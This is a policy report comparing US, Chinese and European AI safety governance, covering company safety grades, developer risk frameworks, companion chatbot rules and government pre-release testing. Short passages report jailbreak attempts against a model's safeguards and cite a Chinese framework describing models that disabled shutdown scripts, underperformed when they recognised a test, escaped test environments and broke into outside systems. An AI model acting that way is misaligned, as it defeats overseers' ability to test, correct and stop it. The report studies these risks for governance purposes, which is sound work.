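| OpenAI (US) | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | C | 2.01 | C | B- | C |
| Meta (US) | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | 0.88 | D- | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | 0.87 | D- | D | C- |
| xAI (US) | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
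| DeepSeek (China) | F | 0.47 | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral (France) | F | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the five American ones 1.78, but the gap between the highest and lowest American scores is larger than the gap between the two averages. Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than xAI. They also beat Meta on current harms, an area based largely on models' results on safety benchmarks and how well their safeguards hold up. All three Chinese companies failed on documented risk assessment, their weakest area, so the safety of their models may be somewhat better than their documentation of it.

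Some indicators favour Western companies. Half of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary schemes: the Seoul commitments, the EU's code of practice, a G7 reporting process, a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, and the institute's own questionnaire. None of the ten covers China's December 2024 commitments. The institute tried to reduce this bias by giving graders a guide to Chinese regulation and including Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, on the panel.

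Companies also lose marks for not disclosing what they do. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can hardly distinguish a company that does little about safety from one that discloses little, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company to return the questionnaire. The grades are good evidence of what companies disclose, but weaker evidence of how carefully they work. DeepSeek received an F for its safety framework because it had not published one, but it has since done so, and that grade is now out of date.

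### Company risk frameworks

In July 2025 two research organisations, the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia, published China's first detailed safety framework, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It takes a developer through six steps: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, comparing it with the thresholds, reducing the risk and assigning responsibility. A "yellow line" is an early warning that a model needs stronger safeguards, and a "red line" marks an unacceptable risk. When the lab tested Chinese and Western models against these lines, none crossed a red line, though most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation.

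The framework sets the limits that the December 2024 commitments lack, but developers do not have to follow it. AI Frontiers reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the lab's findings showed Chinese testing moving closer to American and British work, in both the risks it covered and its methods.

DeepSeek published a summary of its own policy on 3 December 2026. In it the company accepted that frontier models may already have the potential to cause systemic harm, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), a Chinese business newspaper's report. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* sets out three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns by comparing a new model with existing ones in each field:

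- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek may release its weights after the standard safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the best open-weight model, but not the frontier models that companies keep behind controlled services. DeepSeek must analyse it against the company's red lines, add safeguards and get approval from a new ethics committee.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the frontier. DeepSeek may release its weights only with the committee's approval and a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

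If a model's risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can suspend the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), a technology news report.

*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that before DeepSeek releases a model's weights, it will test the model without the guardrails of its own service, which downloaders do not get. This part of the policy is stricter than a typical chatbot test. Concordia AI found that determined attempts to get past V4 Pro's safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and that guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points.

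However, a model's tier can fall because of what another developer releases. Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that can break into ordinary business software, and no downloadable model is as good at it. DeepSeek's model is then at least L2. If a rival releases the weights of a slightly better one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 without becoming any safer. There is some logic to this, since criminals could download the rival's model instead. But it lets the least cautious developer lower the standard DeepSeek has to meet.

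The stricter tiers may also apply less often than they appear to. Concordia judged that the August version of V4 Pro had weaker dangerous abilities than the best open-weight models in every field it tested. On that evidence, the model would have been L1, and DeepSeek could have released its weights without asking the committee.

American frameworks depend on what competitors do, too. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases by making them conditional on competitors' actions.

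Anthropic's argument may hold for a pause it makes alone, which would hurt the company a great deal and might not slow anyone else. The company can also still choose to hold back. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to work on safeguards. But a delay that Anthropic could have ended at any time gives little assurance to a rival deciding whether to slow down.

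Companies on both sides also leave the final decision to insiders. DeepSeek's committee must have at least seven members, drawn from management and teams such as security, legal and product, and it may invite outside experts. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against its executives' wishes. These arrangements can work well while safety and profit align, but they will be tested when the two conflict, as 刘 writes of DeepSeek's policy.

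Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. A department can provide staff and a budget for safety work, but outsiders will learn little from it unless ByteDance also publishes its rules and results.

### Duties to inform the public or the state

Voluntary promises matter less where the law requires disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and explain what part outside evaluators played. They may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Developers must report serious incidents to a state agency, normally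 within 15 days. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

In the EU, more of the information goes to officials. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models write a safety framework and a report on each model, and send both to the AI Office. They publish summaries only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories, though the Act also applies to Chinese developers that sell in Europe.

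In China, a developer's filing with the CAC includes a safety assessment. The CAC publishes the names of the services it has registered, but not their test results. Chinese officials may therefore have seen test results for some of the 813 releases for which SemiAnalysis found no disclosure. Unpublished results would not help a hospital in Ohio or Sichuan decide whether a model is safe to use, and much of the assessment concerns political content. Developers also want more openness from the regulator. Researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba have discussed the system's strengths and weaknesses, and CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* (2025) describes the filing process as opaque for developers.

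European law may already be shaping what Chinese companies publish. The EU code names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. DeepSeek uses an almost identical list and also calls these risks "systemic". Concordia tested V4 Pro for the same risks, and in 2026 the AI Office chose Concordia as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators. A company that wants to sell in Europe has an obvious reason to use the EU's categories, though the resemblance does not prove that DeepSeek wrote its policy for European regulators.

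### Safety as compliance

Leading Chinese laboratories may generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and not as a research priority of their own. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, an American policy organisation, reached this conclusion after talking to people at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). He writes that the laboratories follow government rules, find them burdensome and pay little attention to loss of control. He also says that regulators still care most about political content.

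Several people told Graylin that American limits on chip sales make this worse, because laboratories short of computing power test less thoroughly. That is plausible, but the companies would want more chips regardless of safety. Writing up tests they have already run also takes very little computing power.

Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more hopeful. He describes a growing network of Chinese organisations that study and test frontier models, and says that the Shanghai AI Lab increasingly treats safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. He also considers President Xi's remarks on AI safety at the conference groundbreaking. Triolo's evidence mostly concerns research institutes and the government, so it does not contradict Graylin's account of the companies. Triolo also notes that the Shanghai lab appears to have no legal power to make other developers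 hand over their models before release.

The companies' conduct since then is a better reply. The published Chinese rules did not obviously require Tencent to write 81 pages or DeepSeek to pay for tests it could not veto. But both companies may have expected stricter rules. In September China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 explicitly added loss of control, and officials have since announced plans for a law covering the whole life of an AI system, according to Thorbecke.

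Western companies also respond to legal pressure. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. If Graylin is right, a change in Chinese law would improve disclosure more than any appeal to the companies' conscience. In that case, American officials who want better Chinese safety reports should raise the matter with the CAC as well as the developers.

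### Common reports and mutual restraint

Both sides have the problem, since the best company in the index earned only a C+. Whether one side's failure to disclose harms the other depends on where the model is used. A missing safety report on a chatbot used only in China is a parallel problem. But when American companies build products on a Chinese open-weight model that has no safety report, they have to find the model's faults themselves. Companies are retreating from their pledges to pause at least partly because of rivalry, as some now make those pledges depend on what competitors do.

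A common format for safety reports would give a rival very little help. It could list the risks that the developer tested, whether guardrails were on, how often the model recognised that it was being tested and who ran the tests. DeepSeek, Tencent and the American companies already publish some of this. The format would have to leave out some details of weapons tests, because exact results could guide a criminal. There seems to be interest in China, since several people in Shanghai suggested an international standard for safety evaluation to Graylin without his asking.

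A promise to publish is also easy to check, since anyone can see whether the report is out by launch day. If the model is open-weight, outsiders can rerun many of the tests. The two governments could therefore each require a public report with every frontier release, as California already does, without having to trust each other much.

A promise to stop is much harder to check. An outsider would need access to the model before its release and a limit that the company does not change when a competitor releases a stronger model. DeepSeek keeps the record of its safety margin internal, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause unilaterally.

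## Rules for companion chatbots

Companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or relative and remember the user between conversations, are one of the clearest parallel problems in AI. They have already featured in lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, and China, California and New York have each brought in binding rules for them since late 2025.

### The harm both sides fear

A companion chatbot is always available and nearly always agreeable. Users confide in it, it remembers what they said, and talking to the people around them can start to feel harder by comparison. Some apps also make it awkward to leave. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a Fudan University comparison of Chinese and American rules, cites a Harvard Business School study in which companion apps responded to users' goodbyes by trying to make them feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something.

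AI companions are commonly used in both countries. 辛 cites a 2025 survey by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, in which 72% of teenagers had tried one. In a Chinese survey that year by the research arm of Soul, a social app, nearly 40% of young respondents used AI for emotional company every day. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't show which country has the bigger problem, and the company behind Soul may want the habit to look normal.

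Two American lawsuits drew most of the attention. *我们还是理性人吗？* (辛, 沈 and colleagues, 2026) reviews the court papers. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversation with characters on Character.AI. His mother alleged in her lawsuit that he had told the chatbot of his suicidal thoughts, and that the company neither directed him to help nor alerted his family. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech at that stage and let product-liability claims go ahead. Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether the product had contributed to his death.

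The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They say that the company's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that it did not step in. OpenAI replies that Adam bypassed its safeguards and had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT. The case had not reached trial by July 2026.

If the Raines' account is right, a company can detect a crisis and still fail to respond, which is a good reason for a rule about crises. The evidence on dependence is thinner, because two lawsuits cannot show how many users become dependent or how many of those come to harm.

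China has had no case as widely publicized as the Character.AI case, according to Singer and Sheehan (2026) in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*. Chinese policy discussions cite that case instead. China also had long experience with rules against addiction, including limits on how long minors may play video games.

### China's 2026 measures

The CAC and four other agencies issued the final measures in April 2026, effective 15 July. The measures cover services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. They don't cover customer service, work assistants or teaching tools unless these offer that kind of interaction.

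シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) gives the full text in Japanese translation. Providers may not design a service to replace social contact or create addiction. They also may not flatter users until those users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind the user to watch the time. The service must also stop as soon as the user asks to leave, so it may not use guilt to keep them talking.

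When users register, they give their age and name a guardian or emergency contact. If a 30-year-old in Chengdu tells her companion chatbot that she is about to harm herself, the provider has to offer help and promptly contact the person she named. This could save her life, but users may stop confiding in the chatbot if they know their contact will be called.

Article 14 bans virtual partners, relatives and other virtual intimate relationships for all minors. Other companion services need a parent's consent if the child is under 14. A 15-year-old can talk to a friendly virtual coach without a parent's consent, but not to a virtual girlfriend, even if his parents approve. Providers must identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits and parental controls. The ban will work only as well as the age checks, and the measures let providers choose the method.

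Providers must send a safety assessment to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. This requirement is in addition to China's ordinary registration system for AI services. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000 according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A large company would worry more about the regulator's power to shut the service down.

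Officials softened several duties in the CAC's draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), before issuing the final rule. The draft would have required an employee to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger's sudden arrival could make things worse, and the final version requires only "necessary" intervention. The draft also barred companies from training models on any user's conversations without separate consent. Singer and Sheehan expected this to change because almost all Chinese developers rely on such data, and the final restriction covers only sensitive personal information. Officials also removed a ban on imitating elderly users' relatives.

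The rules for children mostly became stricter. The draft would have allowed a minor any kind of companion with a guardian's consent. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes the final rules as easier for industry overall but stronger on child protection, which seems right. The final text also added the fines.

### American and European counterparts

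California's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It was the first American law on companion chatbots to include protections specific to minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

| Duty | China | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| Say that it is an AI | To all users | To known minors, and where a reasonable person could be misled |
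| Suggest a break | All users, every two hours | Known minors, every three hours |
| Limit dependence | No design aimed at addiction; no obstacles to leaving | No specific duty |
| Respond to self-harm | Offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Refer the user to a crisis service; publish the procedure |
| Protect minors | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent under 14; special mode | Reasonable steps against sexual images and suggestions; a warning that companions may not suit some minors |
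| Report | Safety assessment to the regulator | Yearly crisis-referral figures to the state from July 2027 |
| Enforcement | Warnings, fines, suspension of the service | Lawsuits by injured users |

The two laws are most alike on crises and least alike on dependence. California's bill originally addressed dependence too, by restricting rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that keeps people playing slot machines. 辛 reports that legislators removed the restriction after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the evidence of addiction did not yet justify government action. A California Legislature analysis describes an earlier version that also required independent audits. Legislators removed the audits after business groups objected to the cost. Both countries dropped some of the duties that companies would have found most expensive.

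California and China differ more in enforcement than in the duties they impose. An injured Californian can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A serious injury could cost a company far more than China's maximum fine. But a Chinese regulator can order changes before anyone is hurt, whereas the lawsuit comes after the injury.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice to every user at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. The state's attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California went further for children in September 2026, when its governor signed bills that include limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026).

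Federal rules are less specific. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which predates these chatbots, requires parental consent before a service collects data from a child under 13. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into seven chatbot companies, and Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bipartisan bill that autumn, but neither step obliges companies to change their products.

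The EU relies on its general AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned systems that manipulate people, or exploit weaknesses such as young age, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover the worst companion chatbots, but it is much less clear than China's rule on users leaving a conversation. A company would have trouble telling from the Act's text whether a chatbot breaks the law by pleading with a user not to leave.

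### Labels on AI-generated content

China and the EU have also both decided that people should be able to tell when AI made a picture, video or text. China's labelling rules and a national standard with the technical details took effect on 1 September 2025. The rules combine visible labels with hidden ones in the file's data, and online platforms have to check for the hidden ones. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, expects that companion services will have to follow the same standard.

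Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to add machine-readable marks to AI output, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. It also requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI unless that is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving developers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks. China's system was working about a year before the EU's original date, and it gives platforms a larger role in checking.

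Labeling AI-generated content is less of a domestic matter than regulating companion chatbots. A fake video from a Chinese generator can spread in Germany, and its hidden label helps only if the German user's platform can read it. China and the West would therefore both gain from a common format. The gain would be limited because a determined forger can strip the label or run an open-weight model that never adds one.

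### What has moved between the systems

Ideas for regulating companion chatbots seem to have moved mostly from the United States to China. The Character.AI case gave Chinese officials an example of the harm. California's governor signed SB 243 in October 2025, and the Chinese draft followed in December with similar requirements for notices, break reminders and crisis response. Singer and Sheehan suggest that the similarity may not be a coincidence, because Chinese AI policy specialists follow American rules closely. But break reminders are an obvious idea, and China had already used similar tools against gaming addiction.

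Chinese scholars are studying the American laws. 辛 and colleagues conclude that telling users once that they are talking to a machine is not enough, because a companion can wear down their judgement over months. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) draws on foreign experience to propose fixes to China's measures, such as considering users' mental condition when deciding who needs special protection. The CAC has not adopted these proposals, so they are better evidence that scholars are interested in foreign rules than that those rules have influenced Chinese regulation.

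There is less sign of movement the other way. California's new session limits resemble China's, but American worries about social media could easily explain them. Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that Americans should be more willing to learn from China. He points out that China has written detailed rules on labels and companions without dramatically slowing innovation. American legislators could usefully copy China's practice of pairing a general law with a technical standard that experts can revise. They could then define "emotional interaction" without having to rewrite the statute whenever products change.

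Sheehan also warns against copying the whole approach, and the companion measures show why. The article that forbids encouraging suicide first forbids content that violates "core socialist values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past. Training data must conform to the same values. An American legislature could adopt the suicide rule without these provisions, which the First Amendment would require it to leave out.

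Crisis detection is harder to separate from content control. A provider has to monitor intimate conversations to notice that a user is suicidal, and the same software could search them for political dissent. In China, the same regulator enforces both crisis detection and content control. A Western government that copied China's crisis-detection requirement would need strict limits on what providers may look for and whom they may tell.

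American free-speech law may also prevent the United States from adopting rules on dependence like China's. 辛 notes that US courts have protected both computer code and platforms' editorial choices, so a company could challenge a ban on flattering chatbots. The Florida ruling gives legislators some hope, but it came early in a case that later settled.

### Whether this is cooperation

So far, Sheehan's phrase "AI safety in parallel" describes this more accurately than "cooperation" does. Each country acts for its own reasons, and contact between them helps both to act well. A Chinese official who reads a California bill owes nothing in return, because California did not publish it as a favor to Beijing. If reading a rival's laws counted as cooperation, almost every government would be cooperating with every other.

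Cooperation would begin when one side did something to help the other, such as sharing results. Nobody yet knows whether a reminder after two hours works better than one after three, or whether either works at all. A company could study this by giving the reminder to a random half of its users and comparing how long each half stays. It would learn more that way than from national suicide figures, because suicide is rare and the two sets of rules differ in many ways. California will publish its crisis-referral figures, so Chinese officials will be able to read them. China's measures do not require the CAC to publish providers' assessments. If the CAC released even summary figures, American regulators would learn something and China would lose almost nothing.

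China and the West both have this problem, although the best-known deaths are American. One side's failure seldom harms the other, except through exported apps. China's measures protect the public in China, so an American teenager using a Chinese companion has to rely on American law. ChinaTalk's *The US-China AI Companion Race* argues that there is a larger cross-border risk that intelligence services will exploit the secrets people tell their companions. That risk justifies controlling where the conversations go, but the two sides can still share what they learn about which messages help users in crisis.

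Sharing advice on crisis referrals or parental controls would hardly strengthen a rival. Methods for detecting loneliness need more care, because a company could use them to keep lonely people talking. Compliance with some rules is easy to check, since a tester can pose as a 15-year-old and see whether the app offers a virtual girlfriend. Outsiders would find it harder to check whether a provider contacts a suicidal user's family. But neither government has promised the other anything on companion chatbots, so cooperation depends little on such checks. The larger obstacle is that governments have little motive to cooperate on any parallel problem, so scholars and regulators' staff will probably conduct the exchanges.

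## Governments' capacity to test models before release

A tester can check some rules for companion chatbots by posing as a 15-year-old. Finding out whether a new model could help someone break into a power company's network is much harder, because it takes specialists, a lot of computing power and access to the model before its release. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has a single agency with all three and the authority to act on the results.

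The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the bodies that know most about testing models often cannot give orders, and those that can often lack the staff to test. The Asia Society thinks this gap could stall talks between the two governments even if both presidents want them to succeed. An agreement to hold back dangerous models would need officials who can recognise such a model and officials who can stop its release.

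### Expertise and authority in Washington

CAISI has more experience of testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. It grew out of the US AI Safety Institute and belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have made voluntary agreements to let CAISI evaluate their advanced models. CAISI can recommend that a developer fix a fault, but it cannot license a model or delay its release.

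CAISI's political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations while they implemented a new executive order. The pause must have been short or partial, since CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July.

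The security agencies have more influence. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign computer networks and protects American ones, so it knows a great deal about hacking. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian networks. But the Asia Society points out that neither agency's main work prepares it to judge how a model behaves in general, or how much releasing it would increase biological risks.

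The Department of Energy has come closest to combining the two kinds of knowledge, though only for one danger. Its National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. The agency and Anthropic also built software that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and they are sharing the method with other developers. The department's weapons scientists already knew which nuclear information was dangerous, but no agency has comparable experience with AI systems that resist shutdown.

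### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump tried to give pre-release testing a more settled form on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a process with these steps:

1. The agencies write a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's advanced cyber abilities.
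2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

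If a developer plans to give its model to trusted partners, such as banks and electricity companies, on 1 March, government testers could have it from 30 January. The order does not specify how long the partners should have the model before the public does.

None of this is compulsory, and the order states that it authorises no mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Developers can decline to take part, and they can still release a model that does badly. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, reports that the White House cut the review window from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30, after postponing a signing ceremony in May over worries about American competitiveness. Rivalry is therefore part of the problem with testing, because fear of falling behind shortened the time that testers would get.

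Companies may still find it hard to refuse. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by another law firm, Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but says it creates a substantial system for government review. Washington can also apply pressure in other ways. According to the Asia Society, the Commerce Department used export-control law in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, over fears that adversaries could bypass its safeguards. Companies may prefer to show the NSA their next models rather than risk similar restrictions.

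The order's main weakness is its narrow scope. Its benchmark covers cyber abilities, but the order requires no tests for biological risks or loss of control. It does not name CAISI, and it includes NIST's director only among the officials to consult. CAISI can still test for other dangers under its own agreements, outside the order's formal process.

The agencies apparently met their 1 August deadline. An official said the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then federal agencies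 faced a lawsuit over the secrecy, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train on them and they might reveal what the NSA itself can do. Hiding the procedure is harder to justify, because the public then cannot tell whether the government has tested anything. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed strengthening the order so that confidence in AI systems would rest on evidence that people can verify.

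The White House added another voluntary promise on 29 September. Xinhua's *综述丨前沿模型能力加速跃升 AI治理迎来新考验* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, says that the heads of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and other companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord commits frontier developers to internal controls that keep their systems working as intended. At the end of that month OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests. The June order would have given the government no power to stop the release if OpenAI had decided to go ahead.

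### Registration with the CAC

Chinese law gives the regulator much more control over a launch, because a company cannot offer a generative AI service to the public until the CAC has registered it. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The company checks its training data and prepares its test questions, using TC260's requirements.
2. It tests the model itself or hires an outside tester, and writes a safety assessment.
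3. It applies to the provincial office of the CAC, which reviews the documents and can test the service.
4. If the provincial office is satisfied, the application goes to the CAC in Beijing for a further review.
5. The CAC registers the service and publishes its name, and the company can launch.

TC260's 2024 security requirements set numerical pass marks. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the company's question bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. To discourage companies from blocking every sensitive subject, the requirements include a third sample of questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those.

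A percentage pass mark works reasonably well for testing content. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, and the harm is limited if most of them are rude or biased remarks. But a 90% pass mark makes little sense for dangerous abilities, because one correct set of instructions for a nerve agent could kill people. Testers of dangerous abilities try to find the worst thing a determined user could get from the model, and they can learn little about that from its average answer.

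Registration also comes too late for some risks. It covers services for the public in China, so developers do not have to register models they use only internally. The American agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during tests, and this kind of registration would not have caught them.

Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology support centre, told state television that China still lacks regular specialist testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails (CCTV News, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). In the same report, Li Yangchun, of a cyberspace research academy, describes an approach that combines a company's own assessment, a third-party check and spot checks by the regulator. The third-party check would matter most for new dangers, because few CAC officials are trained to test for them.

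### Who does the technical work in China

The CAC relies heavily on TC260's experts to decide what companies should test. On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, WG9, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for evaluating information security. At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

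Standards may be China's best chance of narrowing the gap between expertise and authority. The Shanghai AI Lab cannot order a developer to hand over a model. But when TC260 writes a standard and the CAC uses it to judge applications, companies have to take it seriously, whatever its formal legal status. CAISI has no regulator that could give its methods similar force. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety, guardrails and companion services, but nothing specifically on biological weapons.

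CAICT does more testing of its own. The 2026 version of its safety benchmark covers deception, loss of control, agents, and particular industries such as energy, finance and transport. Its published results are narrower, and in 2025 they dealt only with hallucinations and the security of coding models. The first results for 2026 covered agents on phones and other devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content but often failed to refuse malicious tasks. CAICT does not name the developers in its published results.

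Other published tests point to the same weakness. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network and does not test models itself, but some of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, which would make it an awkward partner for CAISI.

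The Asia Society found that CnAISDA has good relations with leading Chinese developers, but saw no sign that Chinese testers work as closely inside those companies as CAISI's testers do inside American ones. A new law could change this. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a proposal by scholars for a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities, though the government has published no draft of its own.

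### What Chinese officials now want to test

In practice, China's compulsory tests still mostly concern content, but officials' descriptions of the risks changed considerably in September 2026. On 1 September, Wang Lihong of the CAC warned about loss of control as part of a list of five groups of dangers, set out in CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The list also includes models that find software flaws and agents with full control over a user's computer, for which she gave the example of OpenClaw, an agent program popular in China. She also said that AI makes it easier to enter sensitive fields such as biology and genetics. She presented this mainly as a threat to research ethics, while American officials usually talk about biological weapons.

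Two weeks later, TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the CAC's guidance. Version 2.0 had already mentioned loss of control and misuse for nuclear, biological and chemical purposes, so the main additions concern how agents behave. The new framework warns that models may deceive testers, hide their abilities or refuse users' instructions. It describes reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety evaluations. An appendix gives more detail on managing the risks of agents.

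The framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, says in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the previous version could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. It seems reasonable to expect the same of version 3.0. But until the CAC's pass marks cover the new risks, a developer can probably register a chatbot without showing that it will allow its own shutdown.

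China and the United States have each combined expertise with authority most closely in the areas where their governments feel most vulnerable. The CAC can check models' political speech, and the NSA can assess their hacking ability. This suggests that the gaps in other areas are partly a matter of priorities, and that either government could build similar capacity to test for biological or loss-of-control risks if its leaders cared enough.

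### The British and European bodies

Much like CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute has expertise but relies on companies to give it access voluntarily, and it cannot block a release. It has still done a good deal of early testing. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases and published the results.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents from a developer, require access to a model, and evaluate it directly or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or recall the model. These enforcement powers apply from August 2026. Companies still do not need approval before releasing a model. The office has also struggled to recruit, as Hashim notes in *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda*, and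 its powers will be of little use without people who can run the tests.

| Body | Main subject of its tests | Access before release | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Security risks, including cyber and biology | By agreement | None |
| NSA, under the June order (US) | Cyber abilities | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | None under the order |
| CAC (China) | Mostly content | Required for public services | Can refuse registration |
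| CAICT (China) | Content, coding and agents | No general right | None |
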